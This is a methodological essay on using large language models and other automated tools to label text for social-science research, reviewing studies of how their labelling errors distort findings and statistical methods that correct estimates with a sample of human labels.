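Accuracy limits how large the bias can be. With two groups of equal size, a tool that is 92% accurate can create a false gap of at most 16 points between them, which happens if all its errors are false alarms in one group. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 2 points. Yue and Vance found that tools that agreed more closely with human labels usually distorted the trend less, and that those that agreed most closely never reversed it. But among seven language models set to flag as many comments as the human raters did, the two that agreed best with the raters distorted the trend most.

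## Large language models as annotators

An LLM annotator needs a written instruction but no labelled examples, and it can label 50,000 short posts for a few dollars. This makes it the easiest text tool to use without checking its labels. Researchers also face choices that older tools did not involve, because each combination of model and instruction is in effect a separate tool with its own errors.

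### The case for replacing human coders

In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with paid crowd workers, mainly on tweets and news articles about content moderation, platforms' rules for removing or restricting posts. Haman (2026) reports in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* that ChatGPT was better at labelling relevance, stance, topic and framing, at about a thirtieth of the cost per label. Petter Törnberg later found that GPT-4 labelled politicians' tweets more accurately than both crowd workers and experts. Other early comparisons were less favourable to the models, and in some, crowd workers or experts did better.

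Models have improved a great deal since then. Haman tested 59 of them on sorting 1,000 short posts about academic research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of the posts. However, two advanced language models had written the posts. Those two and a third had also set the reference labels, which Haman then checked, and the test excluded posts that the three labeled differently. The result shows that low-cost models match expensive ones on clear cases, but it is much weaker evidence that they match people's judgments of real posts.

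Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models on 18 existing tasks with real texts. For each task, the table compares the best of the 19 with GPT-4's results from 2023 and with a small model that other researchers had trained on labelled examples. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

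| Task | Guessing | GPT-4 (2023) | Small trained model | Best of 19 models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 33.3 | 76.0 | 36.1 | 75.8 |
| Political ideology | 33.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 26.9 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Implicit hate speech | 16.7 | 3.7 | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| Politeness | 33.3 | 59.7 | 75.8 | 67.8 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 50.6 | 71.6 | 61.9 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 6.4 | 71.6 | 31.4 |

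The gains since 2023 are uneven. GPT-4 did worse than guessing on three of these tasks, probably because many of its replies did not contain a usable label, so part of the improvement may come from newer models following instructions better. There has been no improvement on stance. The last column also overstates how well the new models would perform in practice, because the best model varied by task and a researcher without human labels would not know which to pick.

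Empathy is the most worrying case because all 19 models did worse than guessing. The small trained model reached 71.6, so the human labels do follow a pattern, but the written instruction apparently doesn't convey it. A researcher could not have detected the problem from confidence scores. Jev, a cheaper kind of model that returns a probability for each label, was right on only 38% of the empathy texts where its confidence was highest.

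Some of the remaining gap may come from the tasks themselves. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much by giving the model's instructions to two new human coders and comparing their error rate $h$ with the model's error rate $m$. It attributes a fraction $h/(h+m)$ of the model's errors to the task, so if the coders and the model each depart from the reference on 20% of texts, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task. This split is rather arbitrary because it ignores whether the coders and the model made their errors on the same texts, but the coders' error rate is still a useful guide to how much agreement to expect.

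### How rewording an instruction can create a difference

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. When researchers set it to give its most probable answer, a comment with a 51% probability of "uncivil" gets the same label as one with 99%. Rewording the instruction can shift these probabilities slightly, which changes the labels of only the borderline comments.

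Suppose a researcher has 1,000 comments by supporters of each of two parties, and readers consider 100 in each group uncivil. Party A's supporters also wrote 80 sarcastic comments that readers consider barely civil, and Party B's supporters wrote 20. The model gives each sarcastic comment a 45% probability of being uncivil under the first wording and 55% under the second.

| | Party A | Party B |
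|---|---|---|
| Uncivil according to readers | 10% | 10% |
| Uncivil with the first wording | 10% | 10% |
| Uncivil with the second wording | 18% | 12% |

The two wordings produce the same label for 95% of the comments, and the second is still 95% accurate. But it produces a statistically significant six-point gap between groups that readers found equally uncivil.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured such shifts in tasks typical of business strategy research. Small changes in design, such as rephrasing the instruction or switching models, moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Camuffo and colleagues also cite Jens Ludwig and colleagues, who found that the same choices can change the size, direction and statistical significance of a regression coefficient.

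### A replication of 37 labelling tasks

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how annotation by language models affects research findings. Its title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, with texts that included tweets, party manifestos, survey answers and essays that eleven-year-olds wrote in 1969 about their future lives. For each task, they wrote or borrowed five to seven prompts and ran them on 18 models, from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4o. This produced 13 million labels.

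They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos, or whether tweets containing the word "Trump" more often present content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they ran a logistic regression with the human labels, then repeated it with the labels from each combination of model and instruction.

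A model's conclusion counted as wrong in three cases. In a false positive, the model's labels showed a significant difference (p below 0.05) and the human labels did not. In a miss, only the human labels showed a significant difference. In a reversal, both did, but in opposite directions. The table gives the rates for two of the best models, one of the smallest, and labels assigned at random. False positives are a percentage of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and misses and reversals are percentages of the hypotheses for which they showed one.

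| | False positives | Misses | Reversals | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The study's best-known result is that the best models lead to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. These figures are the overall risk, which Baumann and colleagues calculate by adding the three rates and dividing by two. This method assumes that half of all hypotheses are true. The assumption hardly matters for GPT-4o, whose risk would be 26% if no hypothesis were true and 36% if all of them were. For Llama-3.2-1B, the risk would be 26% if none were true and 75% if all were, so the "about half" figure depends heavily on the assumption.

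Better models made fewer misses and reversals but about as many false positives. A very poor model hides false differences along with real ones, so improving it can reveal both. Westfall and Yarkoni found something similar when they improved a very noisy control variable. These findings give reason to doubt that more capable models will remove false positives automatically.

Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was often far off. GPT-4o's estimates differed from those based on human labels by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them came within 10% of the human-based estimate.

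### Which studies were most at risk

The risk varied widely between tasks, from about 5% for predicting whether a joke on Reddit would be popular to over 65% for some models on tasks such as identifying ideology or framing. Eleven of the 37 tasks used data from Gilardi and colleagues. On these, GPT-4o's risk ranged from 7% for judging the relevance of news articles to 51% for classifying the framing of 150 tweets. Another task used Törnberg's data and required the model to identify a politician's party from a tweet. GPT-4o's risk on this task was 30%. Qwen3-32B, which Baumann and colleagues count among the seven best models, had a risk of 66%, compared with about 62% for drawing conclusions at random.

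A regression to predict wrong conclusions, run on more than 1.4 million results, explained only 15% of the variation. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57% of that explained variation, the task for 21%, distance from the significance threshold for 10%, the model's F1 for 8% and the choice of model for 2.5%. Task and F1 therefore explain only about 3% and 1% of the total variation. Near the significance threshold, the risk of a wrong conclusion approached 70%.

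Two features of the instruction, its level of detail and whether it included worked examples, accounted for about 0.1% of the explained part. Wording matters more than this figure suggests. The regression held F1 constant, so it excluded any benefit a better instruction brings by improving the labels, and the best and worst instructions for a task differed in F1 by more than ten points on average. The regression also had no variable for the exact wording, which can flip a result without making the labels better or worse overall.

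A high F1 score offered limited protection against this risk. When models judged whether a child's essay mentioned being a housewife, some combinations had an F1 of 0.93 but a risk of 50%. The study used a version of F1 that gives more weight to common labels, so a model can score well while handling a rare label badly. The risk was also no lower on tasks where human coders agreed more.

### How much of the error is ordinary noise

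The study defines a wrong conclusion strictly. A difference counts as real if the human labels give p = 0.04 and as absent if they give p = 0.06, so even harmless labelling errors would push some results across the significance threshold.

If a model's labels correlate at 0.8 with human labels and its errors are unrelated to the groups being compared, its test statistic for a small difference between groups will average 0.8 times the human one, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

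| p-value with human labels | Chance of a significant result with the model's labels | Chance of a "wrong" conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.06 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.04 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.001 | 87% | 13% |

Ordinary noise could therefore explain many of the misses, but it cannot easily explain the false positives. Random mistakes shrink differences between groups, so they would make fewer than half of even the closest non-significant results significant. The study found a false positive rate of nearly 70% close to the threshold. Random labels, whose errors are unrelated to the groups, produced false positives in 8% of cases, compared with 26% for GPT-4o. Systematic error is the most likely reason for the excess.

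Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the human and model coefficients differed significantly. For GPT-4o, the coefficients did so in 61% of the wrong conclusions but only 45% of the false positives. Counting only those false positives would lower its false positive rate from 26% to about 12%. This is probably too low, because a small sample can fail to detect a real difference, but it is a sensible minimum.

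A second check allowed for the possibility that some "real" differences in the human labels were due to chance. The overall risk stayed about the same, with more false positives and fewer false negatives. The size of the shift is uncertain, because the paper reports GPT-4o's original false positive rate as 19.7% in this check but 26.3% in its main results.

Other features of the design could push the estimates either way. The researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, so real collections are probably harder to label. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword. The keyword is in the text and may affect the model's labels, as politicians' names affected those of the Polish emotion model, but an author's age or gender is usually not in the text. Studies that compare authors might therefore have fewer false positives. Some tasks used reference labels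 from outside the text. A politician's party came from the public record, and a joke counted as funny if it had received more than 200 upvotes, so a careful human reader would also get many of these labels wrong.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the full study with models from 2026, but narrower studies suggest that the problem remains. Yang and Wang found that the most advanced models still disagree with one another, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reversed the trend in Yue and Vance's news comments. The 31% figure is best treated as a rough estimate for the models of its time. There is stronger evidence that newer models still produce false findings than there is about how often they do so.

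### Two errors that cancelled

Labelling errors can overstate or understate a finding, depending on the model. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on six kinds of tweet-labelling task. Each model has about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the exact error rates are weak evidence of how often the leading models err. The audit is more useful for showing how such errors can mislead.

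In the hate speech task, human coders had labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hateful.

| | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Hateful according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets is exactly right only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and labelled about 68 of the other 285 as hateful, so the total stayed at 215. With the same error rates, it would label 28% of tweets as hateful in a collection where only 10% were. If hate speech fell from 43% to 10% over several years, Zephyr's labels would show less than half of the fall.

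Telling Zephyr to reason briefly before answering reduced its misses to 20.2%. Its estimate of the share rose to 47.0%, which implies its false alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 22%. Both kinds of error became less common, but the estimate got worse because the errors no longer cancelled out. A researcher who chose between the two instructions only by how close the estimated share was to the true one would have picked the one that produced more errors.

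The errors could also change direction from one task to another. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. A study using it would find far too little offensive language, although the same model had given the correct share of hate speech.

On abortion, all three models underestimated opposition. Human coders found that 67.5% of 280 tweets expressed opposition, while Zephyr labeled 27.9% that way and the other two models each labeled 43.9%. The models classified too many tweets as having no clear stance. Even with the best of the four instructions, Mistral, the closest model, was 13.6 points below the human figure. A study relying on any of these models could report that opinion in the tweets was divided when most expressed opposition.

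Kotte calls this "neutrality bias" and relates it to the training that teaches models to give socially acceptable answers. That is plausible, but a model would also choose "no clear stance" if it failed to recognise an indirectly expressed opinion. The audit cannot identify the cause because the three models differ in too many ways.

An instruction that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the human figure, so trying to make a model fairer can make its measurements worse.

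### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Many studies compare people rather than totals, which were what the audit compared. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis Can Introduce Serious Bias* (2025), Julian Ashwin, Aditya Chhabra and Vijayendra Rao studied models that labelled interview transcripts. According to Haman's summary, the models' errors were correlated with the interviewees' characteristics, which distorted the conclusions.

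Suppose researchers use a large language model to identify ambition in interviews with parents about their hopes for their children, and 60% of parents express a clear ambition, regardless of education. More educated parents tend to name a profession, and the model recognises 90% of their ambitions. Less educated parents more often describe a better life in general terms, and the model recognises 65% of theirs. With no false positives, it would find ambition in 54% of the first group and 39% of the second. The study would then report that less educated parents are less ambitious for their children, although the two groups differ only in how they express their ambition.

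Human labels from both groups would reveal this, but interviews are long and expensive to read. Many interview studies, however, are small enough for people to label every transcript, which removes much of the reason to use a model.

### Choosing a model to get a result

Different models and instructions lead to different conclusions, so a dishonest researcher could try several combinations of the two and report the one that gives the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues measured how often this would work by checking whether at least one of their combinations produced each kind of wrong conclusion.

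| | Any of the 18 models | Only the seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| Create a difference where there is none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| Hide a real difference | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Reverse a real difference | about 68% | 19.9% |

The first column supports the study's claim that almost anything can be made to look significant, but it includes models so poor that a reviewer might object to them. The second column is a fairer measure of what a researcher could do without drawing that objection. Even there, a researcher could create a difference in a particular direction for only about 40% of the hypotheses, and someone defending a theory usually needs a particular direction.

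Seven models and five instructions give 35 combinations. If each were an independent test with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 83%. Any method with so many options would give a determined researcher a good chance of getting the result they want, but language models make the search quick and hard to detect. Trying another instruction takes minutes, and a paper that reports only the last one tried looks the same as a paper for which only one was tried. Hiring and instructing new human coders until they produced the desired result would take months.

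Requiring two models to produce the same result offers limited protection against false findings. A researcher using two of the best models with the same instruction could still create a false difference for 61.1% of the hypotheses. Models often share errors, and a researcher who is free to choose the pair can look for two that do.

Honest researchers face a milder version of the same problem. Someone who tries three instructions and drops one because it gives "strange" results may be unknowingly selecting the answer they expected. Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 remedies, most of which require some human labels.

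### Uncertainty that confidence intervals leave out

Even a researcher who picks one model and one instruction in advance has made a choice that could have gone differently. An ordinary confidence interval ignores this, because it covers only the uncertainty from having a sample of texts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes adding the variation between models and instructions. In simplified form, the variance of an estimate is

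$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{instructions}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{M}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source, and $N$, $V$ and $M$ are the numbers of texts, instructions and models. More texts reduce only the first term.

Suppose a model labels 10% of comments uncivil, and this share typically varies by one percentage point across reasonable instructions and by three across reasonable models. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

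| Comments | Usual margin | Full margin, one model and instruction | Full margin, three models and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±6.5 | ±4.0 |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 | ±6.2 | ±3.6 |

With 100,000 comments, the usual margin of error is about thirty times too small. A researcher who reported a one-point rise as highly significant might have found a fall with another model. This can happen only if the models judge the change over time differently, since a model that scores every year higher by the same amount leaves the trend unchanged.

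Messing asked three models to judge which answer was better in 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, under five instructions. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the target value about as often as they should with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. In separate applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

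In the safety application, the choice of model accounted for 44% of the variance and the instruction alone for less than 0.5%. Pairings of model and instruction accounted for another 12%, because the same wording affected different models differently. Testing several instructions on one model would therefore miss most of the uncertainty. These proportions depend on the task and on which instructions a researcher considers reasonable. In a multiple-choice test, one instruction did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the instructions' share of the variance to 70%.

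Averaging several models also has limited value when they share an error. The chatbot test compared its intervals with the average of all the models and instructions, not with the human votes, so good coverage there shows only that the interval reflects disagreement between models. Averaging did raise agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% in one version of the test. But averaging the three models in Kotte's audit would put opposition to abortion at 38.6%, compared with the human coders' 67.5%. A 95% interval that treats the three as a random sample of models would run from about 16% to 62% and still miss the human figure.

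## Correcting estimates with a sample of human labels

Human labels for a small part of the collection can remove an error that several language models share, which averaging the models cannot do. The researcher scores every text with the tool and has people label a random subset. The researcher then calculates the average difference between the tool's labels and the human labels on that subset, and subtracts it from the tool's estimate for the whole collection.

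Few researchers use human labels to correct their estimates. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained classifiers on text. Researchers reported figures such as precision or recall, which require human labels, in 85% of the studies, but they reported correcting their results for the classifier's errors in only one.

### Subtracting the tool's average error

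Suppose a tool has labelled $N$ comments and people have labelled a random $n$ of them. Let $f$ be the tool's label and $y$ the readers' label, each 1 for uncivil and 0 for civil. The corrected share is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

The first term is the share the tool finds in the whole collection, and the second is the average difference between the readers' labels and the tool's in the subset. Averaged over all the random subsets the researcher might have drawn, the second term equals the readers' share for the whole collection minus the tool's share. The sum of the two terms is therefore the readers' share on average, whatever mistakes the tool makes. This holds even if the tool labels every comment uncivil. The first term is then 100%, the second subtracts the percentage of comments in the subset that readers found civil, and the result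 is the percentage they found uncivil.

When the subset is a small part of the collection, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the differences between readers and tool, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the tool's labels. With a large collection the second term almost vanishes, so the precision depends on the number of human labels and on how often the tool disagrees with them.

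Suppose the tool labels 15% of 100,000 comments as uncivil, and people read 500.

| | Tool: uncivil | Tool: civil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: uncivil | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Readers: civil | 30 | 415 | 445 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

The 30 false alarms are 6% of the 500 comments and the 10 misses are 2%, so the tool overstates the share by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 11%. The differences have a variance of 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04², or 0.0784, which gives a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 13.5%. Without the correction, the interval would run from 14.8% to 15.2% and exclude the readers' share.

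A researcher who ignored the tool and used only the 500 human labels would also get 11%, with an interval of 8.3% to 13.7%. The tool is 92% accurate, the same as Perspective on the news comments, but scoring the other 99,500 comments with it narrowed the interval by only a tenth. Labeling another 120 comments by hand would have narrowed it about as much.

### How much a tool adds to the labels

The correction can make an estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. Suppose 2% of comments contain threats, and a tool misses a quarter of them and wrongly flags 4% of all comments. The tool is 95.5% accurate, but the corrected confidence interval is about one and a half times as wide as the one from human labels alone, because the false alarms vary more from comment to comment than the threats do.

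*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the tool's labels a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat p_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\lambda f_j)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the tool, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimator. The software uses the weight that minimizes the variance. In the example with 500 readings, that weight is about 0.58, because a comment the tool flags is 58 percentage points more likely to be uncivil than one it doesn't flag. The interval narrows to between 8.9% and 13.1%. Getting an interval this narrow from human labels alone would take about 880 of them.

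In a large collection, combining $n$ human labels with the tool's scores at the best weight gives an estimate about as precise as one from $n/(1-r^2)$ human labels alone, where $r$ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. The table applies this formula to correlations from earlier cases, assuming they would hold in the new texts.

| Tool and texts | Correlation with readers | What 500 human labels are worth |
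|---|---|---|
| LIWC anger, within each group of student essays | 0.41 | 600 |
| Perspective, news passages | 0.51 | 680 |
| Word list, valence of Polish texts | 0.57 | 740 |
| Perspective, congressional tweets | 0.63 | 830 |
| Trained model, valence of Polish texts | 0.87 | 2,060 |

Most of these tools would save a researcher some reading, but only the last would save a lot.

### From shares to regression coefficients

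Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the same idea to medians and to the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. They note that the estimator for an average was already familiar in survey statistics. For a linear regression with a tool-scored outcome, the corrected slope is

$$\hat\beta=\text{slope of } f \text{ on } x \text{ in all texts}\;-\;\text{slope of } (f-y) \text{ on } x \text{ in the labelled texts}$$

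The second slope measures how the tool's error changes with the predictor, which is what biases an uncorrected regression. If a tool flags civil comments more often when they disclose an identity, researchers can measure the difference in the labelled comments, and the correction subtracts it.

The method assumes nothing about the tool's accuracy, but it does assume that the labelled and unlabelled texts are random draws from the same population and that the tool was not trained on the labels used to correct it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on six datasets for which they already knew the right answer, covering subjects from proteins to incomes. Confidence intervals that treated the predictions as true missed the answer every time. The method needed between 15% and 60% fewer labels to reach a conclusion than an analysis using labels alone. For example, it took 189 labels instead of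 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. None of the six tests measured a social construct in text, where tools may agree less closely with people.

Correcting a classifier's estimates with the same comments it was trained on would remove too little of the error, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on those comments than on new ones. The researcher could set some labels aside for the correction, but then the classifier has fewer to learn from. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead train several versions of the classifier, each without one part of the labels, and check each version on the part it has not seen. They found that this method gave consistently more precise estimates than setting labels aside.

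A researcher can use a language model without training it on their own labels, but a similar problem arises if they try twenty instructions on 500 labelled comments and keep the best. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises keeping the labels for the final evaluation separate from any examples in the instruction.

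### Choosing which texts people read

Reading 500 comments at random is wasteful if most are plainly civil. In the worked example, the researcher could instead read 250 of the 15,000 flagged comments and 250 of the 85,000 others. Readers would find about 31% of these 500 uncivil, because flagged comments make up half the sample but only 15% of all comments. Weighting each group by its true size brings the estimate back to 11%, with an interval of roughly 9.2% to 12.8%, which is narrower than any of the intervals from a purely random sample of 500.

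The weighting works because the researcher knows each comment's chance of selection. Egami and colleagues built a general method on this principle, called design-based supervised learning. It first trains a model on the human labels to predict what readers would decide, using the tool's label and any other information about the text. The researcher then replaces each text's label with a pseudo-outcome:

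$$\tilde y=\hat g+\frac{R}{\pi}(y-\hat g)$$

Here $\hat g$ is the predicted label, $R$ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the text's probability of selection. Suppose $\hat g$ is 0.6 for a comment that readers would label 1, for uncivil, and $\pi$ is 0.005. If the comment is not in the sample, its pseudo-outcome stays at 0.6. If it is in the sample, its pseudo-outcome is 0.6 + 200 × 0.4, or 80.6. Neither number makes sense as a label for one comment, but their average over repeated sampling is 0.995 × 0.6 + 0.005 × 80.6 = 1, which matches the readers' label. The researcher can therefore use the pseudo-outcomes in a regression, and the estimate will approach the right answer as the sample grows.

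Egami and colleagues prove this for any tool, however biased, as long as each text's probability of being selected for human labeling is known and above zero. They tested the method on 18 datasets. On one, they used a regression to relate the topic of congressional bills to the sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. The method's typical error was about 14% smaller than with human labels alone, the same improvement as adding about a third more labels. On the other 17, they estimated how common each category was, using 100 human labels and a language model from 2022. The table shows results for three of those 17, with errors in percentage points.

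| | Misinformation | Emotion | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 77.6% | 70.3% | 56.6% |
| Uncorrected 95% intervals that contain the true share | 0.6% | 67.2% | 0% |
| Corrected 95% intervals that contain it | 96.2% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Typical error, uncorrected | 9.2 | 2.9 | 34.9 |
| Typical error, human labels alone | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

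For emotion, the uncorrected estimates were closest to the truth because the model's bias was only 2 points, less than the noise from using 100 human labels. A researcher could not have known this without labels, and a third of the uncorrected intervals still missed the true value.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use the language model's own uncertainty to guide which texts people label. Their method, confidence-driven inference, asks the model for a label and the probability that the label is right. As people label texts, a second model learns to predict the language model's squared error from its stated confidence. Each text's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of that prediction, so a text with a predicted error of 0.36 is three times as likely to be selected as one with 0.04. The final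 estimate uses these chances to weight the labels and includes the adjustable weight $\lambda$.

Gligorić and colleagues tested their method on politeness in online requests, stance on global warming and political bias in the media. In each setting it needed over 25% fewer human labels than the methods they compared it with. Its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should, while intervals from the model's labels alone often did not.

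The method is described as never less accurate than human labels alone, but that guarantee compares it with human labels selected in the same way, not with a simple random sample. If a model is confidently wrong about sarcasm, the method will rarely select sarcastic comments for human labeling, and each one it does select will carry a very large weight. The estimate remains unbiased, but it could be noisier than one from a random sample. This is a risk in tasks such as measuring empathy, where models can be confident and wrong. Giving every text a reasonable minimum chance of selection limits the added noise.

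### Modelling how the tool makes mistakes

TeBlunthuis and colleagues took a different approach, called maximum likelihood adjustment. In place of an average error to subtract, it uses an explicit model of when the tool errs. In the worked example, the human labels give a sensitivity of 45/55, or 82%, and a false positive rate of 30/445, or 6.7%. The tool's 15% must then satisfy

$$0.15=0.82\,p+0.067\,(1-p)$$

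which gives a true share $p$ of 11% again. In a regression, the sensitivity and false positive rate can vary with other variables, such as whether a comment discloses an identity. For each unlabelled comment, the software considers both possible true labels and weights them by their probabilities. It then finds the coefficients that make all the observed labels most likely.

This works whether the tool scores the outcome or a predictor, but it assumes that the error model is correct. If the tool's mistakes depend on the topic and the researcher leaves topic out of the error model, the corrected coefficient can still be biased. Design-based supervised learning does not need this assumption, because its guarantee comes from how the texts for human labeling are sampled.

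TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared their method with three others in simulations. Regression calibration predicts the true value from the tool's label and other variables. Multiple imputation fills in the missing human labels many times and pools the results. Pseudo-likelihood uses only summary error rates, so it assumes these are the same for all texts. The simulated tools were 72% to 74% accurate, and 100 to 400 of the 1,000 to 10,000 texts had human labels. The table shows which methods recovered the true coefficient of the variable in question.

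| | Predictor, random errors | Predictor, errors related to the outcome | Outcome, random errors | Outcome, errors related to a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | No (wrong sign) | No | No |
| Regression calibration | Yes | No | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pseudo-likelihood | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
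| Human labels alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Estimates from human labels alone also passed every test but were less precise. In the last column, maximum likelihood adjustment did much better than human labels alone only when the collection was large. With few human labels, its intervals for a tool-scored outcome were also inaccurate. These main simulations met the method's assumptions, so they show how it performs when its error model is right. They did not include prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning.

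TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend that researchers label some texts by hand before building or buying a tool. If researchers can answer their question with those labels alone, they do not need a tool.

### Software and advice from 2026

Researchers can now make these corrections with existing software. Fang and colleagues compare six packages and report that only two, dsl and pspa, handle errors in a predictor as well as in the outcome. A researcher studying whether toxic comments attract more replies, where toxicity is the predictor, could therefore use only those two of the six.

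The packages also rest on different assumptions. One, postpi, models the relationship between the tool's labels and the human labels, then uses that model to adjust the results. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this requires assumptions about the form of the relationship, which their own method does not need.

Camuffo and colleagues propose first reducing the noise in automated labels and then correcting the bias that remains. Their protocol labels each text using several models, several sets of instructions and repeated runs, then combines the answers. This makes the final estimate more precise if the combined answers correlate more strongly with human labels than single answers do.

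### When uncorrected labels are safe

Whether a study needs correction depends on its purpose. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, distinguish prediction from estimation. An economist who uses news headlines to predict share prices can check the predictions against actual prices, so the model doesn't need to label the headlines as a reader would. The main danger is that the model may have seen the headlines or the later prices during training, which would make its predictions look better than they are. Researchers can prevent this by using only texts published after the model's training ended.

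In estimation, automated labels stand in for a construct such as partisanship. Egami and colleagues explain that using these labels uncorrected is safe only if their errors are random and average zero at every value of the predictors. Researchers cannot check this without human labels, according to Ludwig and colleagues.

Confirming that a tool is safe to use without correction takes more human labels than it might seem. With 250 labelled comments from each of two parties and the error rates of the worked example, the margin of error around the difference in the tool's average error between the parties is about 5 points, so the check could miss a false gap of 3 or 4 points. The interval around a corrected estimate includes this uncertainty, but a researcher who reports the uncorrected result after a passed check leaves it out.

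### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections on the 37 labelling tasks in which language models had led to many wrong conclusions. They selected texts for people to label in three ways: at random, by choosing those the model was least confident about, or with Gligorić and colleagues' method. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels without correction, or combined the two with a correction. They tested each of the six combinations that used a model's labels with three ways of choosing the model, which made 21 procedures in total, including the three that used only human labels.

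Mixing human and model labels without correction left false positive rates at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference reduced them to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially. However, the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. Human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10% with 100 labels. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% for the best models, and was lower on average than with any method that used a language model.

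Using only 100 human labels limits false findings, but this protection has limited value because so small a sample rarely produces any findings. With 50 labels in each of two groups, a researcher would detect a difference between rates of 10% and 20% only about three times in ten. Baumann and colleagues found that when very few human labels are available, adding labels from a strong model can reduce the overall risk of error.

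Baumann and colleagues describe the rise in missed effects as an inherent trade-off, not a failure of the corrections, which is a good defence against the 60-point figure. In the regression examples, a tool showed a gap of 4.5 points between two equally toxic groups. With 100,000 comments per group, the uncorrected margin of error is 0.3 points. After correction with 500 human labels per group, the gap is zero on average and the margin is 3.2 points. The corrected study would miss many real gaps of 2 points, and finding them reliably would take about 2,700 labels per group. But the uncorrected study also lacked the information to detect such gaps, and its margin was narrow because it was calculated as if the tool made no errors.

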